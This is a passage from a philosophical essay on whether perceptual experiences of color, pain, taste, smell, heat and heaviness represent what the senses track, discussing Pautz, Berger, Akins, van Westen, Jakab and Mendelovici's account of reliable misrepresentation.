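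It is also unclear why color states count as representations at all on Neander's theory. She suggests that representations are elements of a system that evolved to mirror the world through the relations among its elements. Mendelovici and Bourget cannot see how color states satisfy this condition if those states don't mirror reflectances.

Neander could reply that the resemblance holds between the experiences, not between their contents. The experience of violet would then be like the experience of red, even though the properties they represent are quite unlike. This reply is consistent, and the three-light example does not directly refute it. But people who compare a violet flower with a red one think they are comparing the colors of the flowers, and Neander would have to say that they are wrong. Tye and Dretske cannot give this reply, since they hold that experiences differ in character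 only by differing in what they represent.

Mendelovici and Bourget propose instead that color experiences represent primitive colors, which have just the similarities they appear to have. Color states could then be analogs of their contents. But the analog account of representation requires a system that responds to the things it mirrors, and on their view objects have no primitive colors for it to respond to. They say only that the contents might be determined together in some other way, so their proposal preserves the order of the colors but doesn't explain how brain states come to represent them.

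### Hue magnitudes

Byrne and Hilbert try to find the order of the colors in the physical world. Their idea is easiest to understand through the opponent-process theory, the standard explanation of how the brain produces that order. On this theory, the nervous system adds and subtracts the outputs of the three types of cone to form two channels. Activity above the resting rate in one channel goes with a reddish experience, and activity below it with a greenish one. The other channel does the same for yellowish and bluish experiences. If the activity is 0.6 above rest in the red-green channel and 0.4 below rest in the yellow-blue channel, the theory predicts an experience that is 60 percent reddish and 40 percent bluish.

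Opponent-process theory explains why there are exactly four unitary hues, since either of its two color channels can be above or below its resting rate while the other rests. It also explains why people don't ordinarily see a reddish green, because one channel cannot be above and below its resting rate at once. But the theory is simplified. Researchers have recorded from neurons between the eye and the cortex that roughly fit the two channels, but their activity does not match the response curves from experiments on color perception, and the color-sensitive cells of the visual cortex do not fall into two neat classes.

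Byrne and Hilbert describe objects much as Tye does. They propose four hue magnitudes (reddishness, greenishness, yellowishness and bluishness) and identify each with a complicated reflectance property. On their view, orange things have both reddishness and yellowishness, and pure red things have only reddishness. Two colors are alike if they have the same hue magnitudes in similar proportions.

Pautz gives a very simple version of the formulas, in which L, M and S are the amounts of long-, middle- and short-wavelength light that an object sends to the eye. The object is reddish if L exceeds M and greenish if M exceeds L. It is yellowish if L and M together exceed S, and bluish if S exceeds L and M together. This version can't produce the right order for the three lights. The violet light is all short-wavelength, so it comes out as purely bluish. The red light is all long-wavelength, so it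 comes out as half reddish and half yellowish, which puts it nearer to yellow than to violet.

Two changes give the right result in the example. A third of the short-wavelength light counts toward reddishness, which becomes L + S/3 − M, and only a ninth of the long-wavelength light counts toward yellowishness, which becomes M + L/9 − S. A negative value means greenish in the first formula and bluish in the second.

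| Light | L, M, S | Simple formulas | Adjusted formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violet, 430 nm | 0, 0, 1 | 100% bluish | 25% reddish, 75% bluish |
| Yellow, 580 nm | ½, ½, 0 | 100% yellowish | 100% yellowish |
| Red, 650 nm | 1, 0, 0 | 50% reddish, 50% yellowish | 90% reddish, 10% yellowish |

The difference between two lights is the sum of their difference in reddishness and their difference on the blue-to-yellow scale. With the adjusted formulas, violet and red differ by 65 + 85 = 150 points, red and yellow by 90 + 90 = 180, and violet and yellow by 25 + 175 = 200. Violet is now closer to red than to yellow, and red is closer to violet than to yellow, which matches how the colors look.

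I invented the weights of a third and a ninth to give the right answer. A serious version would take them from measurements of human responses to light. Byrne and Hilbert can accept this, but the resemblance between red and violet then has the same status as their reflectance types. It is real, but it stands out from countless other resemblances only because human vision responds to it.

A theorist who adopts hue magnitudes is still a tracking theorist, because the proposal changes only which property a state tracks. It may even help Neander. If color states mirror proportions of hue magnitudes and natural selection favored them for doing so, they qualify for the analog route, and shades that no ancestor encountered can have contents again. But hue magnitudes answer only the structural mismatch, not the qualitative one. Two objects can stand in the right proportions without the proportions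 looking like anything, so the proportions don't account for the reddish quality itself.

### Maxwell and Twin Maxwell

Pautz doubts that hue magnitudes work, but he grants them for the sake of argument and raises a problem that does not depend on which physical property color states track. He asks us to imagine Maxwell, an ordinary human, and Twin Maxwell, his counterpart in a world where humans evolved slightly differently. People in both worlds have the same three types of cone, but the wiring after the cones differs because different mutations happened to survive. The difference does not affect anyone's fitness, and people in both worlds are equally good at picking out fruit among leaves.

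Both men look at a square with the reflectance property that Tye identifies with orange, and their cones respond identically. In Maxwell this leads to equal activity above rest in both channels, the usual state for an experience that is half reddish and half yellowish. In Twin Maxwell the red-green channel is above rest and the yellow-blue channel is neutral, the usual state for an experience of pure red. A second, similar object puts both men into a state with some activity in each channel. Maxwell tends to group it with the square, but Twin Maxwell is less inclined to, because the square produces a unitary state in him and the second object produces a binary one.

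Pautz concludes that the square looks orange to Maxwell and pure red to Twin Maxwell. He argues first that in human beings the state of the opponent channels seems to play a direct role in how a color looks, and that such a small change in evolutionary history should not alter that connection. He also argues that, in worlds like ours, people with the same color experiences should be disposed to sort colors in the same way. This second argument would hold even if the opponent-process theory were wrong.

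Tracking theories imply that the two men have the same experience. On Tye's theory, a state represents what would cause it in optimal conditions, when the visual system works as designed in the environment it was designed for. In those conditions, the same reflectance property causes both men's states. On Dretske's theory, both states have the function of indicating that property. On Fodor's theory, both depend on it in the same way. On Millikan's theory, the systems that use each man's state rely on the property being present to do their jobs. A mercury thermometer and an electrical one can likewise indicate the same temperature while in very different states.

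The obvious reply is to deny that conditions are optimal for both men. Berger mentions this reply in *A Defense of Holistic Representationalism* and notes that Brian Cutter and Tye explain optimal conditions by biological function. On their account, a state could fail to represent its usual cause if the system were not doing what it evolved to do. But Pautz has stipulated that Twin Maxwell's system is doing what it evolved to do. Someone who insists that only Maxwell's wiring is optimal must accept that our species got the one correct arrangement, out of many equally useful ones, by luck. Pautz calls this the Grand Fluke Thesis and finds it very hard to believe.

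A tracking theorist might instead break each brain state into parts and say that the red-green activity represents one hue magnitude and the yellow-blue activity another. Pautz replies that the parts can differ between the two worlds just as the whole states do. A strong red-green response in Twin Maxwell's brain can track the same amount of reddishness that a moderate response tracks in Maxwell's, just as the mercury in two differently calibrated thermometers can stand at different heights at the same temperature.

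Real people differ in roughly the way the two men do. As the disagreements about pure green show, the same light can look unitary to one of two people with normal vision and binary to the other. This does not quite reproduce Pautz's case, because some of the variation may come from differences in people's eyes, and then their color states might not track exactly the same properties. Still, the variation makes it more plausible that differently wired but equally healthy visual systems could make the same surface look different in color to different people.

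The weakest part of the argument seems to be the link between experience and sorting. A tracking theorist could say that both men see the same orange and that the difference between them arises afterward, in how they compare what they see. This would be a strange claim about two people who are both attending to the colors and sorting by them, but it is not contradictory. Berger answers that we ordinarily judge what someone sees partly by what they can tell apart, so a theory of experience that ignored those abilities would no longer explain what it was meant to explain.

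### Tracking the color, matching the shade

If Pautz is right that the experiences differ, a tracking theorist could give up the claim that tracking alone determines experience and hold that both the outside world and the brain's internal organization contribute. Pautz objects that such two-factor theories are only outlines. He says nobody has supplied a rule for determining the color a person experiences from an external property and an internal one, as physics has a rule for calculating the resultant of two forces.

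Some philosophers have since proposed a rule that distinguishes general qualities, such as having a color, from specific ones, such as a particular shade of greenish blue. Under this rule, a person experiences a specific quality when two conditions hold.

1. The person's brain state tracks a general quality that includes the specific one.
2. Of all the specific qualities that the general one includes, this is the one whose structure best matches the internal structure of the brain state.

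Structure can be understood here as a place in an order of similarities. The brain states for red and violet are similar because both involve activity above rest in the red-green channel, so the rule assigns them similar colors, whatever the wavelengths are. Maxwell and Twin Maxwell both track the general quality of having a color, but the rule gives them different experiences because Maxwell's state has the structure of orange and Twin Maxwell's has the structure of pure red. The rule also covers shades that nobody's ancestors saw, since a new brain state can match a new place in the order.

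Pautz also objects to two-factor theories with the case of two people, Bob and Nob. Their receptors respond to different external properties, but their brains are alike past the receptors, and they behave alike. If the external difference changed their experiences, people with the same dispositions would see different colors, which Pautz thinks implausible. The matching rule avoids this result as long as both men track the same general quality, because their internal structures are the same and so their experiences are too.

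The rule's defenders do not settle whether the relevant structure belongs to the neurons, to thought or to behavior, or how to measure a match between a brain state and a color. The rule also would not distinguish between two shades that matched equally well, as they would if the order of the colors were symmetrical. Berger reports, however, that every order of perceptible qualities mapped so far is asymmetrical. The most serious question is what the specific qualities are. The rule assigns a color by its place in an order, so the colors must have an order. Reflectances have one only if a proposal like hue magnitudes succeeds. Primitive colors have one, but if objects lack primitive colors, there seems to be nothing for the brain state to track, even in a general way.

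This proposal is only partly a tracking theory, because tracking determines only that the person sees a color, while internal structure determines which color it is. Its defenders also accept that people misrepresent specific shades much of the time, even in good conditions, because nothing ensures that the shade whose structure matches the brain state is the shade of the object. Mendelovici would welcome this. The mismatch argument concerned which quality people see when they look at a tomato, and tracking no longer determines that quality.

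### Berger's holism

Berger goes further and rejects tracking as the source of perceptual content. He builds on the philosopher David Rosenthal's idea of starting with what a creature can tell apart. Psychologists can show people pairs of colored chips, record which pairs they can distinguish, and use the results to build a map in which red lies nearer to orange than to green. We explain these abilities by supposing that the creature has perceptual states that differ from one another in a pattern that matches the map. According to Berger, each state represents the color at the corresponding place on the map.

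On this account a state has its content because of its relations to other states. Dretske and Tye could allow that a creature might be able to experience only one color, as long as its single state tracks that color, but Berger could not. One objection is that a person can see a single color filling the whole visual field. Berger replies that the relevant relations hold among the states the person is able to have, whether or not the person has them at the moment.

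The three lights cause no difficulty for Berger, because the map is based on how people tell them apart and not on their wavelengths. He identifies each color with whatever set of physical properties occupies a given place in the map. Surfaces that a creature can't tell apart go in the same place, however different their reflectances. Maxwell and Twin Maxwell have different maps, so the same square occupies a different place in each, and they experience it differently.

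Because hardly any two people have exactly the same map, critics infer that on a view like this hardly any two could have the same experience. Berger answers that experiences can be similar enough for practical purposes, and that there are mathematical ways to compare maps of roughly the same shape. He also allows for two standards of accuracy, so Twin Maxwell may see the square accurately by the standard of his own map but inaccurately by the standard of the average human one.

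Berger presents the discrimination account as a replacement for tracking theories, but it keeps much of what made them attractive. A creature's abilities to discriminate are physical facts, and the states that explain them can be brain states. Pautz, by contrast, concludes from the case of the two Maxwells that representing a color is a basic relation, which nothing physical explains, and that color properties never belong to actual objects. Berger objects that this conclusion follows only if it is the best explanation of the case. If the discrimination account explains the case equally well, there is no need to give up a physical account of representation.

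The account gets the order of the colors right partly by making that order part of what colors are. This is legitimate because the order comes from experiments on discrimination, not from people's descriptions of their experiences. But a place in a map consists of relations to other places, and the red of a tomato does not look like a relation to orange and green. Berger has therefore replaced the structural mismatch with something like the qualitative one, unless he can use Boccardi's point that people may see a relational property without noticing that it is relational.

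### Pain, taste and smell

In a later work, *Experiences Are Representations*, Pautz uses the term "internal dependence" for the research finding that the brain's own processing helps shape phenomenal character. He thinks the evidence for it may be even stronger outside color vision, and pain is his simplest example.

According to work by the psychologist S. S. Stevens that Pautz cites, doubling the strength of an electric shock more than doubles the pain. Robert Coghill and others found that the intensity of pain rises linearly with the firing rate of neurons in many areas of the cortex. Suppose, for simplicity, that pain grows as the square of the current. Doubling the current would then quadruple the pain. If the firing rate also quadrupled, the pain would have increased in proportion to the firing rate but not to the current.

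A curve of this kind does not refute a tracking theory by itself. If pain grows as the square of the current, a tracking theorist can say that pain represents the square of the current, which is as physical as the current. But our only reason to choose that quantity is the way our nervous systems respond. Hue magnitudes raised the same problem for color, where the similarity among the tracked properties was real but we had picked it out by our own responses.

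Pautz also claims that the extent or intensity of a bodily disturbance is a very poor predictor of how much it hurts. Rescaling would not remove the mismatch, because similar disturbances would go with quite different pains. A tracking theorist can reply that a poor correlation shows only that people often misrepresent their injuries. The needle of a faulty fuel gauge agrees better with the current in its wires than with the level in the tank, but the gauge still represents how much fuel there is. It therefore matters whether the correlation stays poor when the system is working properly. Pautz maintains that it does, "even under optimal conditions", in a 2010 passage that Berger quotes.

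The findings about cortical activity cannot establish this much. Tracking theorists expect pain to correlate with brain activity, since they think that brain states do the representing. They need to explain why pain correlates poorly with the state of the body, and how poor the correlation is in optimal conditions depends partly on how a theory defines those conditions. The comparison of brain and stimulus therefore supports Pautz most strongly when he combines it with a case like the two Maxwells, in which he can stipulate that everything is working properly.

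Pautz cites research by Smith and others finding that similar tastes produce similar patterns of activity across many nerve fibers. But as Berger reports the argument, two flavors can seem very different although their molecules have similar structures, and two flavors can seem alike although their molecules are quite different. Sound presents a milder version of the problem, since doubling the amplitude of a sound wave does not double how loud it seems.

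The evidence on smell is less one-sided. The same airborne molecules can smell markedly different on different occasions, in strength, pleasantness and even kind. Research on humans and rodents also suggests that patterns of activity across the piriform cortex, a part of the brain that processes smell, are important for sorting smells into kinds. This looks like the situation in taste. But researchers also think these patterns help a smell stay the same when the mixture of molecules changes, as the mixture from a familiar food does. A tracking theorist could take this to show that smell tracks the food, or some stable feature of it, and that it was a mistake to compare experiences with single molecules.

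Pautz puts much more weight on this research than on imaginary cases about brains in vats or people who see red where others see green. In *Ignoring the real problems for phenomenal externalism* (2014), a reply to David Hilbert and Colin Klein, he says that both sides had overlooked the best argument against the view, which is that it conflicts with decades of psychophysics and neuroscience. In *Is Pain Representational?* (2023), Murat Aydede offers another largely empirical argument, this one about pain, against realist versions of the view that an experience's character consists in what it represents.

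Cutter and Tye defend a tracking account of the painfulness of pain. One way to defend such an account is to say that pain represents the size of an injury and perhaps also how bad the injury is for the animal. A shock of twice the strength may be more than twice as dangerous, and the same cut may threaten one species more than another. This harm depends on the animal's body and way of life but not on how anything feels, so a nervous system could evolve to track it.

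Pautz has a pain case that parallels the two Maxwells and seems designed to rule this out. Two creatures from different worlds have the same bodily disturbance in the leg. Their relevant brain areas fire at very different rates, and one creature behaves as though the pain were much worse, but the two states have the function of indicating the same disturbance. To answer the appeal to harm, Pautz would have to add that the disturbance is equally harmful to both. That is harder to stipulate for pain than for color. Sorting two chips slightly differently makes no difference to anyone's survival, but a creature that feels the same wound much more intensely will rest longer and take fewer risks. Natural selection would therefore probably act on the difference in intensity.

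## Hotness: what the skin responds to and what is felt

A thermometer can measure how hot something is, but no instrument can show which of two people with normal vision has found pure green, or how much a wound ought to hurt. Temperature readings can therefore be compared with what people feel, as in a demonstration that John Locke discussed in the seventeenth century. In one version, a person keeps one hand in water at 40 °C and the other in water at 20 °C for a few minutes, then puts both hands into a bowl of water at 32 °C. This water feels cool to the hand that was in the hotter water and warm to the other hand.

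Something similar happens without any preparation. In a room at 20 °C, a steel rail feels much colder than a wooden table, although a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Brette explains in *Sensory modalities and the sense of temperature* that the body produces heat, which warms the objects that receive it, and that metal conducts heat well while wood does not.

In the first moments of contact between two thick bodies, a textbook formula gives the temperature where they meet as the average of their temperatures, weighted by each material's effusivity, a measure of how readily its surface exchanges heat. If skin has an effusivity of 1, wood has roughly ⅓ and steel roughly 10. When the wooden table and steel rail are both at 20 °C, skin at 33 °C falls to about 30 °C on the table, since (33 + 20 × ⅓) ÷ 1⅓ = 29.75, and to about 21 °C on the rail, since (33 + 20 × 10) ÷ 11 = 21.2. If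 the table is cooled to 15 °C, the skin touching it is still at about 28 °C, so the table feels warmer than the rail even though it is colder. The effect reverses when the objects are hotter than skin. At 60 °C, the wood brings the skin to about 40 °C and the steel brings it to about 58 °C, which is hot enough to burn.

Objects ranked by how hot they feel are therefore not ranked by temperature, which is a structural mismatch like the one for violet, yellow and red. A tracking theorist can try to dismiss it as an illusion. Mendelovici distinguishes illusions, which are predictable side effects of a system that is right most of the time, from reliable misrepresentation, which rules out the system's being right most of the time. The three-bowls case could well be an illusion in this sense, because people rarely have one hand fresh from hot water and the other from cold. The case of steel and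 wood is harder to dismiss because people touch different materials all day.

### Warm receptors and cold receptors

The skin contains two kinds of thermoreceptor, nerve endings whose firing depends on their own temperature. Warm receptors fire faster as the skin warms from about 30 to 45 °C. Cold receptors work over a wider range and fire fastest somewhere between 20 and 30 °C, so a cold receptor can have the same steady rate at two temperatures. Some cold receptors start firing again above about 45 °C, and a hot metal point can feel cold at certain spots on the skin.

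Both kinds respond more strongly to change than to a constant temperature. When the skin cools suddenly, cold receptors fire in a burst and warm receptors go quiet, and then both settle toward a steady rate, a process physiologists call adaptation. If the skin stays anywhere between about 30 and 36 °C, the feeling of warmth or cold eventually fades. Outside that range it weakens but does not disappear. Within the neutral range, skin temperature can drift by several degrees unnoticed if it changes more slowly than about half a degree per minute.

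This explains the three-bowl experiment. In the last bowl, the hand from the hot water cools and the hand from the cold water warms, and the receptors respond to those changes. For the first few moments, the hand that feels cool is the warmer of the two.

The receptors also cover the body unevenly. Cold receptors outnumber warm ones, and people notice much smaller temperature changes on their lips and cheeks than on their feet. Ezquerra-Romano describes small spots of unusually high sensitivity within a single body part in *Revisiting a classical theory of sensory specificity*. Early researchers reported that many of these spots produced only warm sensations or only cool ones, and they took each spot to mark the endings of a single nerve fiber. These reports helped support the theory that each sensory quality has its own class of fibers. Ezquerra-Romano's study re-examines how consistent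 and stable the spots are. Sensation also depends on the size of the stimulated area, so warm water feels warmer to a whole hand than to one finger.

### What a feeling of heat might track

When a cup of coffee warms a hand, heat flows from the cup into the skin, the skin warms, and the receptors change their rate of firing. Hill (2022) points out in *Perceptual Experience* that, on causal accounts of information, a state that carries information about one link in such a causal chain also carries information about the others. In his example, the visual state of someone looking at an apple tree would carry information about the images on the retinas as well as about the tree, although the person sees only the tree. Each tracking theory therefore needs a further rule to select one link as the content. The candidate links for heat and cold behave differently in the two demonstrations.

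| Candidate | Both hands in the 32 °C bowl | Steel and wood at 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the object | Same for both hands | Same for both |
| Heat flow | Out of the hand from the hot bowl, into the other hand | Out of the hand, much faster into steel |
| Skin temperature | Higher in the hand from the hot bowl | Lower on steel |
| Change in skin temperature | Falling in the hand from the hot bowl, rising in the other | Larger fall on steel |
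| Danger or benefit to the body | Little for either hand | Little from either |
| *What the person feels* | *Cool in the hand from the hot bowl, warm in the other* | *Steel much colder* |

Neander's rule of taking the most distant candidate selects the object's temperature. Tye's theory could select it too, since he could say that hands fresh from hot and cold water are not in optimal conditions. Steel and wood at the same temperature are more of a problem for him, because a healthy hand at its usual temperature reacts differently to them, and nothing in the design of the skin makes wood rather than steel the right material for judging temperature.

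A theorist looking for the external quantity that correlates best with the feeling, as an information-based theorist might, would probably choose heat flow, which gives the right result in both demonstrations. On the heat exchange model, thermal experiences represent the rate at which the body and its surroundings exchange heat. But an adult resting comfortably in a cool room gives off about 100 watts of heat and feels neither hot nor cold, so a neutral feeling does not correspond to zero heat flow. The model also fits poorly with what people infer, because someone who puts down a hot cup expects it to still be hot, although heat has stopped flowing into the hand. Van Westen (2023), in *The Philosophy of Temperature Perception*, examines several arguments for the model and concludes that they do not show that it is better than the simple view that we feel temperatures.

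Fodor's test of asymmetric dependence seems to imply that the feeling of heat represents something in the skin. Hot coffee would stop causing the feeling if warming of the skin stopped causing it, but warming of the skin would still cause the feeling if hot coffee stopped doing so, perhaps because the person was wearing a thick glove. Fodor could avoid a similar result for COW by saying that cows affect the eye through countless patterns of light, so no single pattern is a rival candidate for the content. This answer is less convincing for heat, because almost everything that feels warm does so by warming the skin.

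Content about the skin does fit some experiences, such as feeling that one's feet are cold. The coffee itself, however, seems hot, and many cases are mixed. Someone who presses cold fingers against a warm cheek feels the cold fingers with the cheek and the warm cheek with the fingers, and the fingers may also simply feel cold. Van Westen discusses a 1960s debate about the difference between feeling that a body part is cold by touching it and feeling this without touching it. His own theory has separate representations for the temperatures of the body's core, particular areas of skin, and external objects.

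These mixed cases make the second premise of the mismatch argument harder to apply to heat than to color. The red of a tomato clearly seems to belong to the tomato. But we cannot always tell by introspection whether a feeling of warmth is about the thing touched, the skin or the whole body, so we have a less definite content to compare with what the feeling tracks.

### Akins on what the thermal sense is for

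Van Westen began his research expecting temperature to be a simple test case, with one sense devoted to one well-defined physical quantity. He soon found that Kathleen Akins (1996) and Richard Gray (2013), in the two most prominent recent philosophical papers on the subject, denied that the thermal system represents temperatures at all.

Akins uses the way the skin senses temperature to challenge naturalistic theories of content, which tend to assume that a sense detects some property of the environment and that its states correspond to that property. The skin's response to a given temperature depends on which part of the body is involved, how warm the skin was beforehand and how fast the temperature is changing. This would make for a bad thermometer, but it suits a system that protects the animal, because a sudden loss of heat can matter more than a steady one and some parts of the body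 are in more danger than others. Akins calls such sensory systems narcissistic because their responses are organized around what a stimulus means for the animal rather than what the stimulus is like in itself.

This gives the mismatch argument a biological explanation of why a sense might fail to correspond to the physical property its stimuli share, which it lacked in the case of red. It also does not depend on introspection, so it could persuade someone who doubts that people can tell by introspection whether a felt quality is simple.

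The two arguments have different conclusions, though. The mismatch argument rests on the assumption that an experience represents some definite property. Akins questions whether the sense's function is to represent a property of the environment. She does not propose a rival content, and her argument does not support the view that phenomenal character supplies one.

A tracking theorist can also accept most of what Akins says. On Millikan's theory, a state's content depends on what its users needed to do their jobs. The feeling of heat leads people to pull a hand away or look for shade, and these responses helped their ancestors when tissue was in danger or the body was getting too hot. Millikan could therefore say that the state represents danger or benefit to the body, and her theory would predict the features that make the skin a poor thermometer.

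Danger and benefit do not match the felt quality, however. A cold drink is more beneficial and pleasant on a hot day than when someone is already shivering, but it feels about as cold in both cases. A state that represented only danger or benefit would leave out this shared coldness. Van Westen argues that pain from heat signals a disturbance of the body's balance that is bad in itself, and he extends this account to ordinary warmth and cold because he sees no sharp break between them and pain. The drink example suggests that the extension explains why warmth can be pleasant or unpleasant better than it explains why it feels warm.

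Van Westen agrees with Akins that evolution did not give people simple thermometers in the skin, and that our thermal sense exists to keep body temperature safe and prevent tissue damage. He denies that this stops it from representing temperature. He thinks philosophers often assume too much about representation, for instance that a state can represent something only if the two reliably occur together, or only if states closely resemble what they represent. On his view, representation depends on how a system uses information to perform its functions.

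He is right that protecting the body and representing temperature are compatible, since a body that could not register in any way that its skin had reached 45 °C could do little to protect it. But if we loosen the requirement that a state correlate reliably with the temperature it represents, the system's function must do more to determine the state's content. The function of avoiding tissue damage fits "too hot for this skin" at least as well as it fits "45 °C".

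### Jakab on temperature and molecular motion

Byrne and Hilbert's reply about red is also available here. Felt hotness might be a physical property even if feeling it does not reveal its physical nature. The obvious candidate is temperature, which in a simple gas corresponds to the mean kinetic energy of the molecules.

Byrne and Hilbert used temperature to defend their view of color. They imagined a population of intelligent thermometers that measure temperature with limited accuracy, differ slightly from one another, and have no other way to check their readings. The thermometers suspect that they represent something like molecular kinetic energy but cannot prove it, because they have no theory of intentionality. There are still exact facts about the temperature, and Byrne and Hilbert suggest that there could likewise be an exact fact about which surfaces are pure green, even if nobody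 could ever discover it.

Jakab, in *Reflectance physicalism about color*, rejects the comparison. He contrasts the disagreements about pure green with the effects of temperature, such as melting and thermal expansion, which do not vary from person to person. He concludes that identifying temperature with mean kinetic energy is unproblematic compared with identifying hues with reflectances.

Even if Jakab is right, his contrast does not weaken the mismatch argument about hotness. The identity reply needs two claims, that felt hotness is temperature and that temperature is molecular kinetic energy. His contrast supports only the second. The three bowls and the steel rail cast doubt on the first, and the fact that ice melts in the same way for everyone does not remove that doubt. Felt hotness also varies more than hue in one respect, since the same water can feel different to two hands of the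 same person at the same time.

The contrast does help the tracking theorist indirectly, through the psychological role of thermal experience. Someone who feels that a pan is hot will expect butter to melt in it, water to sizzle, and the pan to cool if left alone, all of which are effects of temperature. So by the test that counted against reflectance, thermal experience does seem to represent something close to temperature, which makes it harder to call the identity poorly motivated.

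A critic could answer that people learn that things which feel hot melt butter, just as they learn that red berries are ripe, and that learned associations do not show what a feeling represents. The objection seems fair, but it also applies to the critic's own use of psychological role. If learned expectations are not evidence, the critic needs a way to tell which inferences come from an experience's content and which come from later learning.

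Jakab says that perception reveals a property if perceiving it and then reflecting on it can lead someone to a concept of its nature that makes no reference to perception. On his view, perception reveals shape but not color. Heat seems to be like color in this respect. Many eighteenth-century chemists could feel hot objects as well as anyone today, yet they thought heat was a fluid.

Jakab argues that color experience gives no insight into the physical nature of color because its basic qualities have no parts for reflection to work on. A camera image of an airplane landing has parts that correspond to parts of the event, whereas a red bulb that lights up at each landing does not. Feelings of warmth are more like the bulb. Hotness is therefore like shape in that there is an independent test of whether experiences of it are accurate, but like color in that those experiences give no insight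 into its physical nature. This lack of insight does not refute the identity, since Byrne and Hilbert never expected experience to reveal the nature of what it represents.

The feeling also has a structure that temperature lacks. Warmth and cold seem to be opposites with a neutral point between them, and cold feels like something in its own right rather than a small amount of heat. Physical temperature rises from absolute zero with no neutral point, and cold water simply has a lower temperature than hot water. This difference is harder to explain away as ignorance of a hidden nature, because it concerns how the felt qualities are related to one another.

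### Hot for this body now

A tracking theorist can explain the neutral point by treating hotness as relational. On this proposal, to be hot is to be hot for a particular body, or body part, in its present state. The water in the third bowl is cool for one hand and warm for the other, so both sensations are accurate. Steel at 20 °C is colder than wood at the same temperature for a hand at 33 °C because it cools the hand faster. Warmth and cold are opposites because things can depart from the body's neutral state in either direction.

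Fever also fits the proposal. As a fever begins, a person often shivers and feels cold even though their core temperature is above normal. This happens because the body has raised its target temperature and has not yet reached it. A teleosemantic theory could easily select a relational property of this kind, because shivering and seeking warmth help the body only when its temperature is below the target.

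The objection that a felt quality does not seem relational is weaker for hotness than it was for red. Coffee does not seem to be hot only in relation to someone's hand. But people readily say that a swimming pool is cold when you first get in, whereas nobody says that a tomato is red when you first look at it. A person who feels that the pool is cold may be right while leaving out the body that it is cold for, just as a child who has never heard of time zones may be right in saying "It is noon." The relational view therefore removes more of the mismatch for hotness than it did for color.

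A relation between the water's temperature and the state of a hand does not account for the quality of warmth itself. The same kind of relation could hold between the water and a thermostat, and it does not explain why warm water feels the way it does rather than the way cold water does. As with red, a tracking theorist who explains this quality by appeal to the nervous system still has to say why the water itself seems to have it.

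Someone who holds that thermal experience represents simple qualities, as Mendelovici holds that color experience does, would describe the third bowl differently. The water cannot be simply hot and simply cold all over at once, so the feeling in at least one hand is wrong, and there is no reason to trust one hand over the other. The natural conclusion is that the water has neither quality and both feelings misrepresent it. A phenomenal intentionality theorist can accept this uncomfortable result, but most tracking theorists cannot, because they hold that ordinary contact with warm or cold water is the sort of occasion that fixes what the feeling represents.

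## Heaviness, sweetness and wrongness: useful representations that may always be false

If no water is simply hot or cold, every feeling of warmth is mistaken, and if nothing has primitive red, every experience of a ripe tomato as red is mistaken too. An obvious objection is that senses like these would never have evolved, because eyes and brains use a lot of energy and natural selection should not have favored a sense that was wrong every time.

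Mendelovici answers that a representation can be useful even if it is always false. For example, people who were always wrong about the color of tomatoes could still find the ripe ones.

### A test that is reliable but not valid

Statisticians call a test valid if it measures what its designers want to measure, and reliable if it gives about the same result each time the same person takes it. Mendelovici uses the SAT, an admissions test for American colleges, as her example. A student who takes it twice gets roughly the same score, but some critics say it predicts success in college badly. If they are right, the scores track something other than aptitude, perhaps hours of preparation or parents' income. Similarly, a representation that reliably misrepresents tracks one property and represents another.

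A hallucination is like a one-time computer fault in grading a test, and an illusion is like the predictable distortion in the scores of students whose first language is not English. Either problem can affect an otherwise valid test.

Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, defines a representation R of a property P as reliably misrepresenting for an organism if and only if it meets three conditions.

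1. R represents P.
2. Whenever the organism uses R to attribute P to something, the attribution is false.
3. These attributions reliably occur together with some type of state of affairs.

If nothing is colored, the representation of red meets all three conditions, because it represents redness, is false of every tomato, and regularly occurs when ripe tomatoes are in view. The second condition covers only attributions, so a person could still correctly think that red is more like orange than like blue, or that a certain object is not red. The definition is relative to an organism. On a planet just like Earth except that its objects really were colored, people with the same representations would usually be right.

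An earlier version of the second condition required only that most of the attributions be false. Artiga (2013), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, showed that this included cases that pose no problem for teleosemantics. Cockroaches, for example, have fine hairs at the rear of the abdomen that respond to moving air, and when a fast enough gust activates certain neurons, the cockroach runs. According to teleosemantics, this neural activity represents a nearby predator, for the same reason that a beaver's tail slap represents danger. Most gusts probably have some other cause, so the state is usually false, but natural selection can favor an alarm that is only occasionally right if missing a predator means death. Mendelovici accepted the correction, though she doubts that false alarms with so many different causes would have counted as reliable anyway.

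### Sugar, a dictionary and a murder

Suppose that nothing is really sweet or bitter in the way it tastes. Things that taste sweet are high in sugars such as sucrose and fructose, and things that taste bitter contain one of many compounds, a lot of them toxic. An animal that swallows what tastes sweet and spits out what tastes bitter gets energy and avoids poison. For this to work, the two groups must taste different, and each must taste the same from day to day. Natural selection acts on what the animal eats, so it cannot favor a true representation over a false one that leads to the same meals.

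Sweetness shows how a false representation could be useful, but it gives little reason to think that the representation is false. Heaviness may be a better example, because people make a characteristic mistake about it. Someone in a dark room can recognize a particular dictionary by how heavy it feels, and people can tell many materials apart by lifting them. But someone might infer from the dictionary's heaviness that it would be hard to lift on the moon. A 3-kilogram dictionary weighs about 29 newtons on Earth and about 5 on the moon, so on the moon it would feel about as heavy as a half-kilogram paperback does on Earth.

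Mendelovici suggests that the experience of heaviness represents a property of the dictionary alone but tracks a relation between the dictionary and the Earth. The tracking explains why people recognize the dictionary in the dark, and the misrepresentation explains the mistake about the moon, which would be a reasonable inference if the dictionary had such a property.

She offers this only as one possible explanation, and a tracking theorist has at least two others. Someone who feels that the dictionary is heavy may, like the child who knows nothing of time zones, be right about it here and wrong only in assuming that the same holds everywhere. Or the feeling may accurately represent the dictionary's mass, which is a property of the dictionary itself and stays the same on the moon. The mistake would then be to suppose that mass alone determines how hard something is to lift. The bad inference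 therefore shows only that falsity is a serious candidate explanation, which is all Mendelovici needs if her complaint is that tracking theories rule it out in advance.

Her third example comes from ethics. Moral anti-realism, as she uses the term, is the view that nothing is right or wrong. If it is true, every thought that an act was wrong is false, even when the act was a murder. People would still reliably think of murders as wrong, and such thoughts could be useful, for instance by helping a group discourage killing.

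Wrongness is a less clear example than sweetness, because societies have disagreed about which acts are wrong. The definition can accommodate this, since it applies to one organism at a time, and a single person's moral judgments may be quite regular. But the causes of the representation vary so much between societies that wrongness fits less well with the cases Mendelovici's argument rests on.

### Why tracking theories exclude clean cases

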